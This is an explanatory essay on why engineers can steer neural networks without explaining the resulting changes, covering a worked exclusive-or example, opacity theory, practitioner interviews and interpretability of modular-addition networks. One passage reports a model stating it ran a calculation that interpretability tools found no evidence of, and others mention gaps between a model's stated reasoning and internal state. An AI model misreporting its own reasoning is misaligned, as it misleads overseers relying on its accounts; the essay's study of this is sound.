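# Why engineers can adjust a neural network without being able to explain how its behaviour changes

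## What engineers can adjust in a neural network and what an explanation would require

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The inputs might stand for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the outputs for a label or the next word of a reply. The numbers that the program multiplies by are set by an automatic procedure called training, not by a programmer. Training makes many small corrections to these numbers until the outputs are close to the ones the engineers want.

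Engineers can usually push a neural network toward an output they prefer by changing the data it trains on, the scores it trains against, or its adjustable numbers directly. They often cannot predict which other outputs will change, or explain afterwards why those changed and others did not. A network with three adjustable numbers, small enough to work through on paper, shows part of the reason.

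### Weights, activations and the gradient

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function to produce its activation. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) reviewed the field for *Nature*, the most popular such function was the rectified linear unit, or relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Engineers arrange units in layers, so that the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

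A weight sets how strongly one unit in a neural network influences another, and it keeps its value from one input to the next until someone trains or edits the network. An activation is a unit's output during a single run, and it generally changes with the input. Engineers usually count biases among the weights, since training adjusts both in the same way.

Training requires a measure of the error, which is how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs. The gradient gives, for each knob, how much the error would grow or shrink if someone turned that knob up very slightly. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with another small batch of examples. The chain rule of calculus makes the gradient practical to compute in a network with many layers. A small change in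 a weight changes one activation, which changes the activations after it, and the program multiplies the rates of change at each step.

The gradient therefore provides powerful but limited information. It is the slope of the error at the current weights, so it is generally exact only for vanishingly small changes. It also covers only the examples used to compute the error. A gradient computed on ten sentences about cooking doesn't show how changing the weights would affect a sentence about chess.

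### The four things engineers adjust

Engineers make most adjustments through the gradient, by choosing what it is computed from. The simplest choice is the training data. A language model starts with random weights and is trained on a huge body of text. After each attempt to predict the next word, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of weights in such models at billions or even trillions. Engineers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company fine-tunes ChatGPT's models on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models.

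Reward signals spare engineers the work of writing out the right response. In OpenAI's description the model receives a prompt and produces responses, a set of signals scores them, and the update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers also decide how much each signal counts toward the total. (OpenAI speaks of their "relative weighting", which has nothing to do with the weights inside the network.)

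Whether a network learns from data or from rewards, nobody chooses the value of any particular weight. According to Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the environment the system learns from, and the values of the weights follow from those choices. Developers can look up the values afterwards, but that is different from having picked them for a reason.

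Engineers can also skip training and overwrite chosen weights directly. Quanta Magazine compares this to brain surgery with a scalpel fine enough for single neurons, though the hard part is knowing which weights to change. Finally, engineers can alter activations while the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model returns to its original behaviour when they stop. They may record some activations from one prompt and insert them into the run on another, or they may add the same list of numbers to a layer's activations every time, which is called activation steering.

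### One target, several ways to reach it

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

f = v1·relu(x1 + x2) + v2·relu(x1 + x2 + b), with v1 = 1, v2 = −2 and b = −1.

The weights from the inputs to the hidden units stay at 1 throughout. The first hidden unit adds the two inputs. The second adds them and subtracts 1, so its activation is 0 unless the sum exceeds 1. On (0,0), both activations and the output are 0. On (1,0) and (0,1), the activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. On (1,1), the activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 1·2 − 2·1 = 0. The network therefore outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is the function logicians call exclusive or.

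The example comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The chapter also shows why the relu is necessary. Without it, the two layers are equivalent to a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the best such sum gives 0.5 for all four inputs.

Suppose an engineer wants f(1,1) to be 0.5. On that input both hidden units are on, so the formula reduces to 2·v1 + v2·(2 + b). The gradient of the output has three entries:

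- The slope for v1 is 2, the activation of the first unit.
- The slope for v2 is 2 + b = 1, the activation of the second unit.
- The slope for b is v2 = −2, because a change in b passes straight into the second unit's activation and v2 then multiplies it.

The output has to rise by 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by each slope gives three changes, any one of which would be enough: raising v1 by 0.25 to 1.25, raising v2 by 0.5 to −1.5, or lowering b by 0.25 to −1.25. These answers are exact because the output changes linearly with each number as long as the other two stay fixed and the second unit stays on. Normally, a slope would give only an approximate answer for a step of this size.

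Training would ordinarily change all three parameters together. If the error is (f − 0.5)², its slopes at the start are −2 for v1, −1 for v2 and 2 for b. Subtracting one eighteenth of each slope from its parameter changes v1 to about 1.11, v2 to about −1.94 and b to about −1.11. The output is then 0.494, slightly below the target, because v2 and b are multiplied together and the gradient leaves out the effect of changing both at once. Steering would also work, without changing any weight. Subtracting 0.25 from the second unit's activation (after the relu) on every run gives 2 − 2·0.75 = 0.5.

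| Adjustment | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(1,1) | f(1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| v2 = −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| v1 = 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| b = −1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One gradient step on all three | 0 | 1.11 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Second activation lowered by 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An engineer who looks only at f(1,1) has almost no basis for choosing between the changes. Testing the other original inputs helps somewhat. It shows that the v1 edit also raises f(1,0) to 1.25 and that steering has a larger side effect, adding 0.5 to the output on every input. But the v2 and b edits agree on all four original inputs and differ at (1, 0.5), where one gives 0.75 and the other 1.0. Getting the target output at (1,1), or even passing the original tests, therefore does not determine the network's behaviour on other inputs.

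### Local control and global explanation

The engineer in this example used three slopes at one input to gain local control, which is the ability to move chosen outputs on chosen inputs toward a target. A global explanation is more demanding because it must describe what a network computes across its inputs and predict the effects of changes not yet tried.

This network is small enough to explain. Both hidden units receive the same sum, s = x1 + x2, so the output depends on s alone. The output is zero for negative s. From s = 0 it rises with slope v1 until it reaches a bend at s = −b, where the second unit switches on and the slope becomes v1 + v2. With the original numbers, the output rises to 1 at s = 1 and then falls, reaching 0 at s = 2. Anyone who knows this can predict every result in the table, and the effect of any other change to v1, v2 or b that keeps the bend to the right of zero.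 Changing v2 affects the slope only after the bend. Changing v1 affects the slope both before and after it, which is why f(1,0) changed. Changing b moves the bend, so with b = −1.25 the output rises to 1.25 at s = 1.25 before falling.

A correct explanation of a single output falls well short of that. At (1,1), a small increase in x1 lowers the output, so x1 counts against a high output there, but at (0.5, 0) increasing x1 raises the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar divide in the history of the field. Researchers built local attribution methods to find out why a model made one decision. In a later line of work, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers study how a model solves a general class of problems. Their early studies looked for "global" explanations by examining what the parts of a network do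 across many decisions.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. This definition is looser than global explanation as defined above, because someone could meet it by using some knowledge of the mechanisms to control the network, without being able to predict its behaviour in general. Philosophers dispute how much control should count as understanding, but someone planning an edit to a deployed model needs to predict its behaviour either way.

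A network probably has more than one global explanation, if an explanation has to name the parts that produce the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, on the same exclusive-or task and enumerated every candidate explanation. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that perfectly reproduce its behaviour on their own. Each circuit had about 536 readings on average, where a reading assigns logical steps to units in a way that fits their activations. These incompatible explanations all meet the criteria that researchers in the field use.

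The result is less damaging to the small example than it may sound. The output rises and then falls as the sum increases, and every correct account must be consistent with this fact about the function. The accounts of Méloux and colleagues differ on which units carry out which steps, which would matter to an engineer about to alter one of those units. Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility of a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation need only predict well or allow successful manipulation. Several accounts could meet that standard at once.

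### Why this kind of reading fails at billions of weights

The small network was easy to understand for reasons that mostly don't apply to larger ones. Its two inputs acted as one number, so its whole function fits on a single graph. A language model takes in too many numbers for any graph to show what it does with them. Someone also chose the small network's whole-number weights by hand. *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that gradient descent, the training procedure described above, would not usually find such simple weights even for this task, and that its result depends on the random starting values. The training examples specify what the output layer should produce, but not what the hidden layers should do. So a trained hidden unit has no assigned role, and someone has to work out what role it plays, if any.

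The number of cases also grows exponentially with the number of units. For a given input, each relu is either on or off, and as long as that pattern stays the same, the network is an ordinary weighted sum. Two units allow four patterns, of which the small network uses three. A hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Most may never occur in practice, but the rest would still be too many to check by hand. Even comparing two networks can be hard. Søgaard (2024) notes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that ten parameters in a layer have more than 3.5 million equivalent orderings.

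An engineer who removes a component from a network and sees no change may be wrong to conclude that the component did nothing. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found many separate clusters of components doing exactly the same thing in a single model. In other experiments, they switched off one part and saw other components change their behaviour and take over its function. Zednik adds that many networks represent abstract properties of their data in ways that do not correspond neatly to individual weights. Knowing those representations would help explain such a network's behaviour more than knowing the individual weights.

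There is some disagreement over what makes neural networks opaque. Zednik points to nonlinear interactions between weights, which make it "almost impossible to understand, predict, or systematically intervene" on how an input becomes an output. Søgaard thinks size is enough by itself and nonlinearity is not. A relu is as easy to understand as a tax that applies only above a threshold. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, is nonlinear but easy to read, while most people can't follow one with millions of rules. Søgaard proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is opaque in this way, but doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only cause.

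Søgaard's case looks strong on why a particular input led to a particular output, but nonlinearity seems to explain more of the difficulty in predicting what else an edit will change. In a single weighted sum, adding d to one weight adds d times the matching input to the output. This rule holds for every input, however many weights there are. A relu breaks it. In the small network, lowering b by 0.25 leaves f(1,0) at 1, while raising b by 0.25 drops f(1,0) to 0.5, so an edit can have a side effect even when its reverse is harmless. Anyone can trace this effect in a network with two units. With billions of weights, an engineer can still find a side effect by running the edited model on the affected input, but only if someone has thought to try that input.

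### What remains opaque to a designer with full access

People call neural networks opaque for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the engineers who built them. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which applies her scheme to medical AI, calls the first intentional concealment, as when a company keeps its model secret. The second is technical illiteracy, as when a user lacks the training to read code or mathematics. The third is cognitive mismatch, where even a fully trained person who can inspect the system may not be able to make sense of it. Burrell describes this as a mismatch between optimization in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

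A system can be opaque because it is secret or because it is complex, and either can occur without the other. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a black box to outsiders because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. A large language model whose weights anyone can download is not secret, but its computation is too complex to follow. Doboszewski and Elder write that opacity of this kind "affects all users equally", and that includes the people who made the system.

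A court order could end secrecy, and a course in machine learning could end a lack of training. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) suggests that building explanations into a system could help with both a lack of training and the mismatch of scale, but that secrecy can be hard to remove and removing it is not always desirable. A designer with full access has no secrecy or lack of training to overcome, so only the mismatch of scale remains.

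Søgaard distinguishes two ways a neural network can be opaque to experts. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it produces the outputs it does from its inputs. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. Søgaard compares the two corresponding kinds of explanation to reasons a doctor might give for diagnosing cancer. The doctor could point to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that the symptoms match those of past patients who had the disease.

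Inference opacity applies to the designer of a large network. Every multiplication in a run is explicit and, as Søgaard observes, someone could in theory print them all out. But the printout would be far too long for anyone to follow.

Training opacity depends less on size. Søgaard argues that even a network with two parameters has it, because training adjusts each parameter over many examples in a random order, and the final values can depend on that order. For example, someone who finds the exclusive-or network with v2 = −1.5 can explain everything it computes without knowing whether a person typed that value in, training produced it, or random initialization happened to set it.

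A designer who kept the complete training history has more to work with than someone who has only the finished weights, and Søgaard grants that the process is then no longer inaccessible. But the record is still hard to turn into a usable account. Søgaard estimates that summarising the history of a network with n parameters and m batches of data means summarising at least m × n² interactions. For a million of each, which is small by present standards, that comes to 10¹⁸. A full record would not necessarily supply the missing theory either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "learning opacity" for a lack of understanding of the learning process itself, which can persist even when every step can be observed.

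## What designers say about their own models

A designer with full access to a network still faces the mismatch of scale, as Dean Pomerleau did in 1991, when he was a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University teaching a neural network to drive a Humvee. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which first appeared in *Nature* in 2016, the network received camera images and learned to copy his steering. On each trip, Pomerleau drove for a few minutes to train it, then let it steer by itself. This worked until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved to one side, and he had to grab the wheel.

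Pomerleau had written the program, but he couldn't find the fault by inspecting the network's weights, because what a network learns is spread across many of them. Back in the lab, he tested the network's responses to a wide range of images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road ran. It steered wrongly at the bridge because the bridge looked different.

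Presumably the roads he trained on had grass along them, so steering by the grass gave the right answer nearly every time. The exclusive-or network had the same problem on a smaller scale, since two edits agreed on all four original inputs but differed at a point nobody had tested. Pomerleau could get the steering he wanted on ordinary roads, but he didn't foresee the swerve and could explain it only afterwards. He identified the cue, which is enough to expect trouble on other roads without grass, but he didn't explain how the weights turned a picture of grass into a steering command. He told the story from memory twenty-five years later, but its central claim is an experimental result, which makes it better evidence than most of what designers have said since.

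### Interviews with practitioners, 2019 to 2023

Four groups of researchers later questioned practitioners more systematically. They asked about an earlier generation of models, not all of which were neural networks.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and social media. They asked when and why interpretability had come up in each person's work, what made it difficult and what would help. Model builders showed a "general uneasiness" with models whose logic was inscrutable or too complex to trust. Most of the 22 wanted better tools for seeing how a neural network arrives at a prediction. One wanted to trace errors to their root causes, and another wanted a global structure describing how the model works.

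The existing tools disappointed many of them. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to a particular output. A data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because his results varied widely with the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he wouldn't call that good enough.

Hong and colleagues invited acquaintances in industry who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to explain a model's results to others, then asked them to suggest more people. The sample therefore leans toward people who had already had difficulties, so the study is useful for understanding what those difficulties are but much less useful for estimating how common they are.

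Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, drew on 36 interviews at Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. They found that developers have a "strong intrinsic need" to understand their models, and that most of the data scientists wanted to know how a model reaches its decisions. The number of data scientists is unclear, because the paper gives 19 in the text but 11 in the accompanying table. The interviewers worked from hypotheses such as "XAI [explainable AI] improves the development process", which may have encouraged interviewees to agree, and they published no direct quotations from interviewees.

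Wanting to understand a model doesn't show how well someone already understands it. Decker and colleagues' more telling finding is that the data scientists tended to dislike taking responsibility for what they had built, because they struggled to test it accurately and to understand its risks. Some still relied entirely on performance figures and black-box tests, which compare inputs with outputs without examining what happens in between. The researchers attributed this partly to doubts that explanation tools could handle complex models.

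Neither study has much on what happened when someone changed a model, but Hopkins and Booth (2021) asked about this directly in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. They interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups and other smaller organisations. Their questions included "What do updates and changes look like?" and one about setbacks after a launch.

A director of engineering at a pet-care startup described a model that worked on videos of dogs. Whenever the team collected more videos, it retrained the model on all its data, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. The team considered building a separate model for each breed, so that adding one breed couldn't worsen the results on another. But that would have meant testing many models, and the team expected them to do worse on mixed breeds. It decided instead to avoid new kinds of data, whose effects it couldn't predict, until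 users' needs made them strictly necessary.

An interviewee at a shopping startup said the company had tuned its recommendation model for click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click on, and the model began recommending fuzzy pictures and "weird" content. The model was meeting its objective, but its recommendations were no use to customers. The team responded by checking more strictly what the model produced for given inputs.

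The fuzzy pictures are weaker evidence of opacity than they seem. The team wanted the model to get clicks, and it did. Someone who could read every weight in the model might still not have predicted that people click on fuzzy pictures, because that is a fact about people. The dog videos are more relevant, since the team wanted the model to stay good at what it already did and retraining sometimes made it worse. But Hopkins and Booth took both cases from a single interviewee's account and give no measurements for either.

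For *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), Amershi, Begel and colleagues interviewed 14 software engineers at Microsoft, most of them senior, and received 551 replies to a survey about working practices, challenges and "dream tools". They describe models as "entangled". In a system with several models, each one affects how the others train and perform, even if separate teams build them and keep the code apart. Improving one model can therefore make the whole system worse. For example, if a translation model has learned to compensate for the usual mistakes of the speech recogniser that feeds it, correcting those mistakes could make the translations worse.

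This entanglement is between whole models, so it isn't evidence that functions are mixed together inside a single network. Amershi and colleagues also present it as their own synthesis of the data, conversations with experts at Microsoft and earlier research, and don't count how many respondents had encountered it. One respondent said that in ordinary practice, when a model did badly on some category, a person looked at the errors and would "then hypothesize to figure out problem source". Pomerleau's investigation must have started the same way, but he went on to test the network.

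### What AI company staff said in 2025 and 2026

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, he says, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses some words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He compares training a model to growing a plant, whose exact shape nobody can predict from the water, the light and the trellis. He writes that people understand and sometimes control such systems "at the level of principles but not in detail".

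The plant comparison seems to capture how little engineers can explain but understate how much control they have. An engineer can use the gradient to calculate roughly how every weight should change to adjust one output, whereas a gardener can't calculate how every cell should change to move one leaf.

Amodei also has a stake in interpretability research. In his essay, he argues for more of it, invites people to apply for jobs doing it, and writes that Anthropic will try to turn it into a commercial advantage. But a company selling AI models gains little from telling customers that it can't explain them. The admission is also far from total, since he describes concepts and chains of reasoning that researchers had already found inside models. He would bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, though in December 2026 Anthropic's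 interpretability team announced a shift from trying to fully explain networks to safety work that could pay off within 18 months.

A model's output stated that the model had run a calculation, but Josh Batson, one of the company's researchers, said that the team's techniques "reveal no evidence at all of this having occurred" (Fortune, 2025). The techniques may have missed something, but if they didn't, designers can't fill the gap in their own understanding simply by asking the model what it did.

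In September 2026 VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, wrote that the people behind AI admit they can't fully control it because they don't fully understand it. None of the company staff they quote says quite that:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and "no one fully understands the consequences of this". That is a statement about effects on the world, and he could have made it about a technology whose workings were perfectly clear.
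- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He was talking about checking whether models behave as intended, and thought that keeping up would take new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.
- Google DeepMind described its interpretability tools as "a microscope" for finding gaps between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state.

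The plainest remark about design in the column comes from Alex Mallen, who says "you're sort of growing it". Mallen works at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that does not make the models. Of the three comments from company staff, Hubinger's is the most relevant because he was describing a difficulty in his own job. OpenAI's accounts of two faulty ChatGPT updates are more informative than any of these remarks because they link particular changes to particular effects.

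### What designers mean by "black box", and whether they mind

People who call a system a black box, or say they don't understand it, may be describing different kinds of ignorance. The head of analytics at a real-estate company told Hopkins and Booth that the term applied equally to teams, processes and other companies' software, and had let an engineering team go for refusing to explain its work. Disclosure would fix that problem, but not the one described in Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, where researchers can look inside a model and still "don't immediately understand what we're seeing". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in an interview quoted by Campolo and Crawford (2020), called it "anyone's guess" why deep networks learn so readily from images and speech. That question is about training in general, and someone could answer it without being able to explain any particular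 decision a network makes.

Developers also disagree about how much this matters. Hopkins and Booth interviewed an executive at a shopping startup who said they "don't mind the unknown of black box" unless it causes harm. The chief technology officer of a machine-learning consultancy said that "nobody wants a black box model". Hopkins and Booth found that practitioners were often ambivalent when they thought harm was unlikely. A data scientist working on intensive care, interviewed by Hong and colleagues, didn't think the team could "get away with providing a black-box model", because its users would never accept one.

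The stakes don't account for all of the disagreement. An executive at a medical diagnostics startup saw no need for explanations because the product only supports a human who makes the diagnosis. Hopkins and Booth found this sort of reasoning troubling. They point to research in which people tended to defer to a model's predictions even when they could do better alone.

Some developers reply that people are black boxes too. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that everyone trusts their brain, yet "you have no idea how your brain works". A head of machine learning whom Hong and colleagues interviewed argued that developers at least know what data a model has seen and what inputs it is acting on, while a person asked to explain a decision may not know what influenced it. This is a reasonable defence of using a system nobody can fully explain. It is less helpful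 to someone about to change one, because a company can retrain a model overnight and release it to every customer the next morning, which it can't do with an employee.

Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, warned in VentureBeat against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. He argued that reliable performance under real conditions is what matters in practice. Most technologies have to meet roughly that standard. But evidence of reliability applies only to the version tested, so the team with the dog videos had to gather it again after every retraining.

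### What testimony cannot show without experiments

Designers can overestimate or underestimate how well they understand a model. Hopkins and Booth cite a study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists at a large technology company, who over-trusted and misused interpretability tools and generally couldn't explain the tools' visualisations. Five of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees said that looking at sets of inputs and outputs gave them enough insight into a model, which may have been true, but the interviewers couldn't check. Other designers may understand less than they could. Few of the organisations in Hopkins and Booth's study had invested in interpretability tools, so when designers said they couldn't explain a model, it was probably sometimes because nobody had tried very hard to.

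Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights* combines interviews with fieldwork in computer vision labs, and describes models that become "epistemically opaque yet meaningful" as researchers interpret them together. Researchers can work well enough with a shared interpretation even if it is wrong about the mechanism.

None of the four interview studies asked practitioners to write down what a change would do, then made the change and compared the results, which would have directly tested whether they could predict side effects. Interviews can record only the surprises people noticed and the explanations they could give that day. Pomerleau didn't know why the Humvee swerved while he was sitting in it, but he did after his tests. Anyone with the same network could also check his explanation without relying on his memory or honesty, by moving the grass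 in the picture and leaving the road where it is. If he is right, the steering will follow the grass.

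## Two small networks whose weights can be explained

Moving the grass in Pomerleau's pictures would test one claim about one cue. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made claims about most parts of a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They tested these claims similarly, by altering a part and checking whether the behaviour changed as the claim implied. They could be this thorough because their network only adds two numbers.

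The network adds numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap round to zero at 113, as hours do at 12. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models. An embedding turns each number into a list of 128 values, an attention step combines the lists, and 512 relu units process the result. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. Going by its dimensions, it has roughly 227,000 weights.

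There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training question right but did badly on the test questions, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the test questions climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

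### Addition by waves

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles. Its embedding represents a number a by the values cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. The attention step and the relu units combine the waves for a and b into waves for their sum, which amounts to using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. The last layer of weights then gives each candidate answer c a score, which is the sum over the frequencies of

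cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and partly cancel. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores of some answers to 100 + 50, with the simplifying assumption that all five frequencies count equally.

| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
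|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 37 from 45, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn of the circle. The other frequencies separate them clearly. The wrong answers with the highest totals are the two that are 16 away from the right one, such as 53, and their totals are only 2.59. Since the total depends only on the distance between c and the right answer, the margin is the same for all 12,769 questions.

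### Testing the account by removing frequencies

The network's correct sums are weak evidence that it uses this formula, because any correct method of addition would produce them. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested the formula by removing frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss (the measure of error in training), while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been noise.

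They also found that in 433 of the 512 individual units, a formula built from waves of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the activation. When they replaced all 433 activations with the formulas, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by 3%. If the account is right, the relu units should affect the scores through just ten combinations of activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Blocking only those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

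The explanation also accounts for the late jump in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the network memorised the training questions in the first 1,400 passes. It then built the wave algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, without visibly improving on unseen questions. Test accuracy jumped when weight decay, a constant pressure toward smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. But this tracking relied on knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

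### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether networks always arrive at it. They trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found another algorithm, which they named the Pizza. It uses the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from 2 to 8. Each answer has its own line, so the line nearest the midpoint gives the sum.

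This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formula for the Pizza's score has an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, that shrinks toward zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

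The two accounts therefore predict different results from the same edit. If someone cuts the embedding down to one circle, a Pizza network should fail on pairs of numbers that are certain distances apart, while in a Clock network the distance should make no difference. Zhong and colleagues made the edit in one network of each kind, and both predictions held. A global explanation has to support this sort of prediction. Ordinary accuracy tests could not have supplied it, because both networks answered everything correctly before the edit.

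The network's width and what Zhong and colleagues call its attention rate largely determined which algorithm it learned. At a rate of 0 the attention step treats all positions alike, and at 1 it uses weightings that the network has learned. Low rates led to the Pizza and high rates to the Clock. The switch between them was fairly sharp and came at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the rate matters because the Clock needs multiplication, which learned attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. An engineer who lowered the attention rate for some other reason could have changed the algorithm without being able to tell from the test accuracy.

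Many of the networks Zhong and colleagues studied used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clear circles. The researchers left detailed analysis of the others for later.

### Disputes and gaps in the explanation

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that it doesn't clearly separate, like 37 and 45 above, and the groups overlap at the right answer. They also showed that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

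In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks and the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to the relu units in the supposed Clock network formed the filled disc expected of a Pizza, not a circle. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice".

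*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), on the other hand, found almost no trace of the Pizza's extra factor in the final scores of networks trained to add modulo 31. Both findings could be right, because one concerns a middle layer and the other concerns the output. The paper also gives a reason to distrust good fits, since the Clock's formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial scores made with the Pizza's formula. The evidence that these networks use waves looks solid, but researchers still disagree about how the middle of the network combines them. This disagreement, like the one over Méloux and colleagues' rival circuits, matters most to someone about to edit that part.

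The original explanations by Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues described what goes into the relu units and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Each unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value is proportional to the cosine in the scoring formula. The error in this kind of approximation can be calculated, so Yip and colleagues could use the weights to bound the error without running the network on every pair of numbers.

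That seems a good standard for a complete explanation. It should include what the activations stand for and how each layer computes the next, and put a limit on how much it leaves out. Without that limit, an engineer can't tell whether the unexplained part is harmless or will cause the next side effect. Even a complete explanation need not cover why training led to these weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats that as a separate question, which earlier work on modular addition had not fully answered. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attempts to explain both how two-layer networks compute their answers and why training leads to their weights.

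### A tractor controller written weight by weight

In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, write the second network's 253 weights directly instead of training it. Twenty times a second, the network receives the shape of the path ahead, the angle of the tractor's front wheels, the angle the controller has commanded and the network's last four outputs. It outputs how fast to turn the wheels, up to 15 degrees a second.

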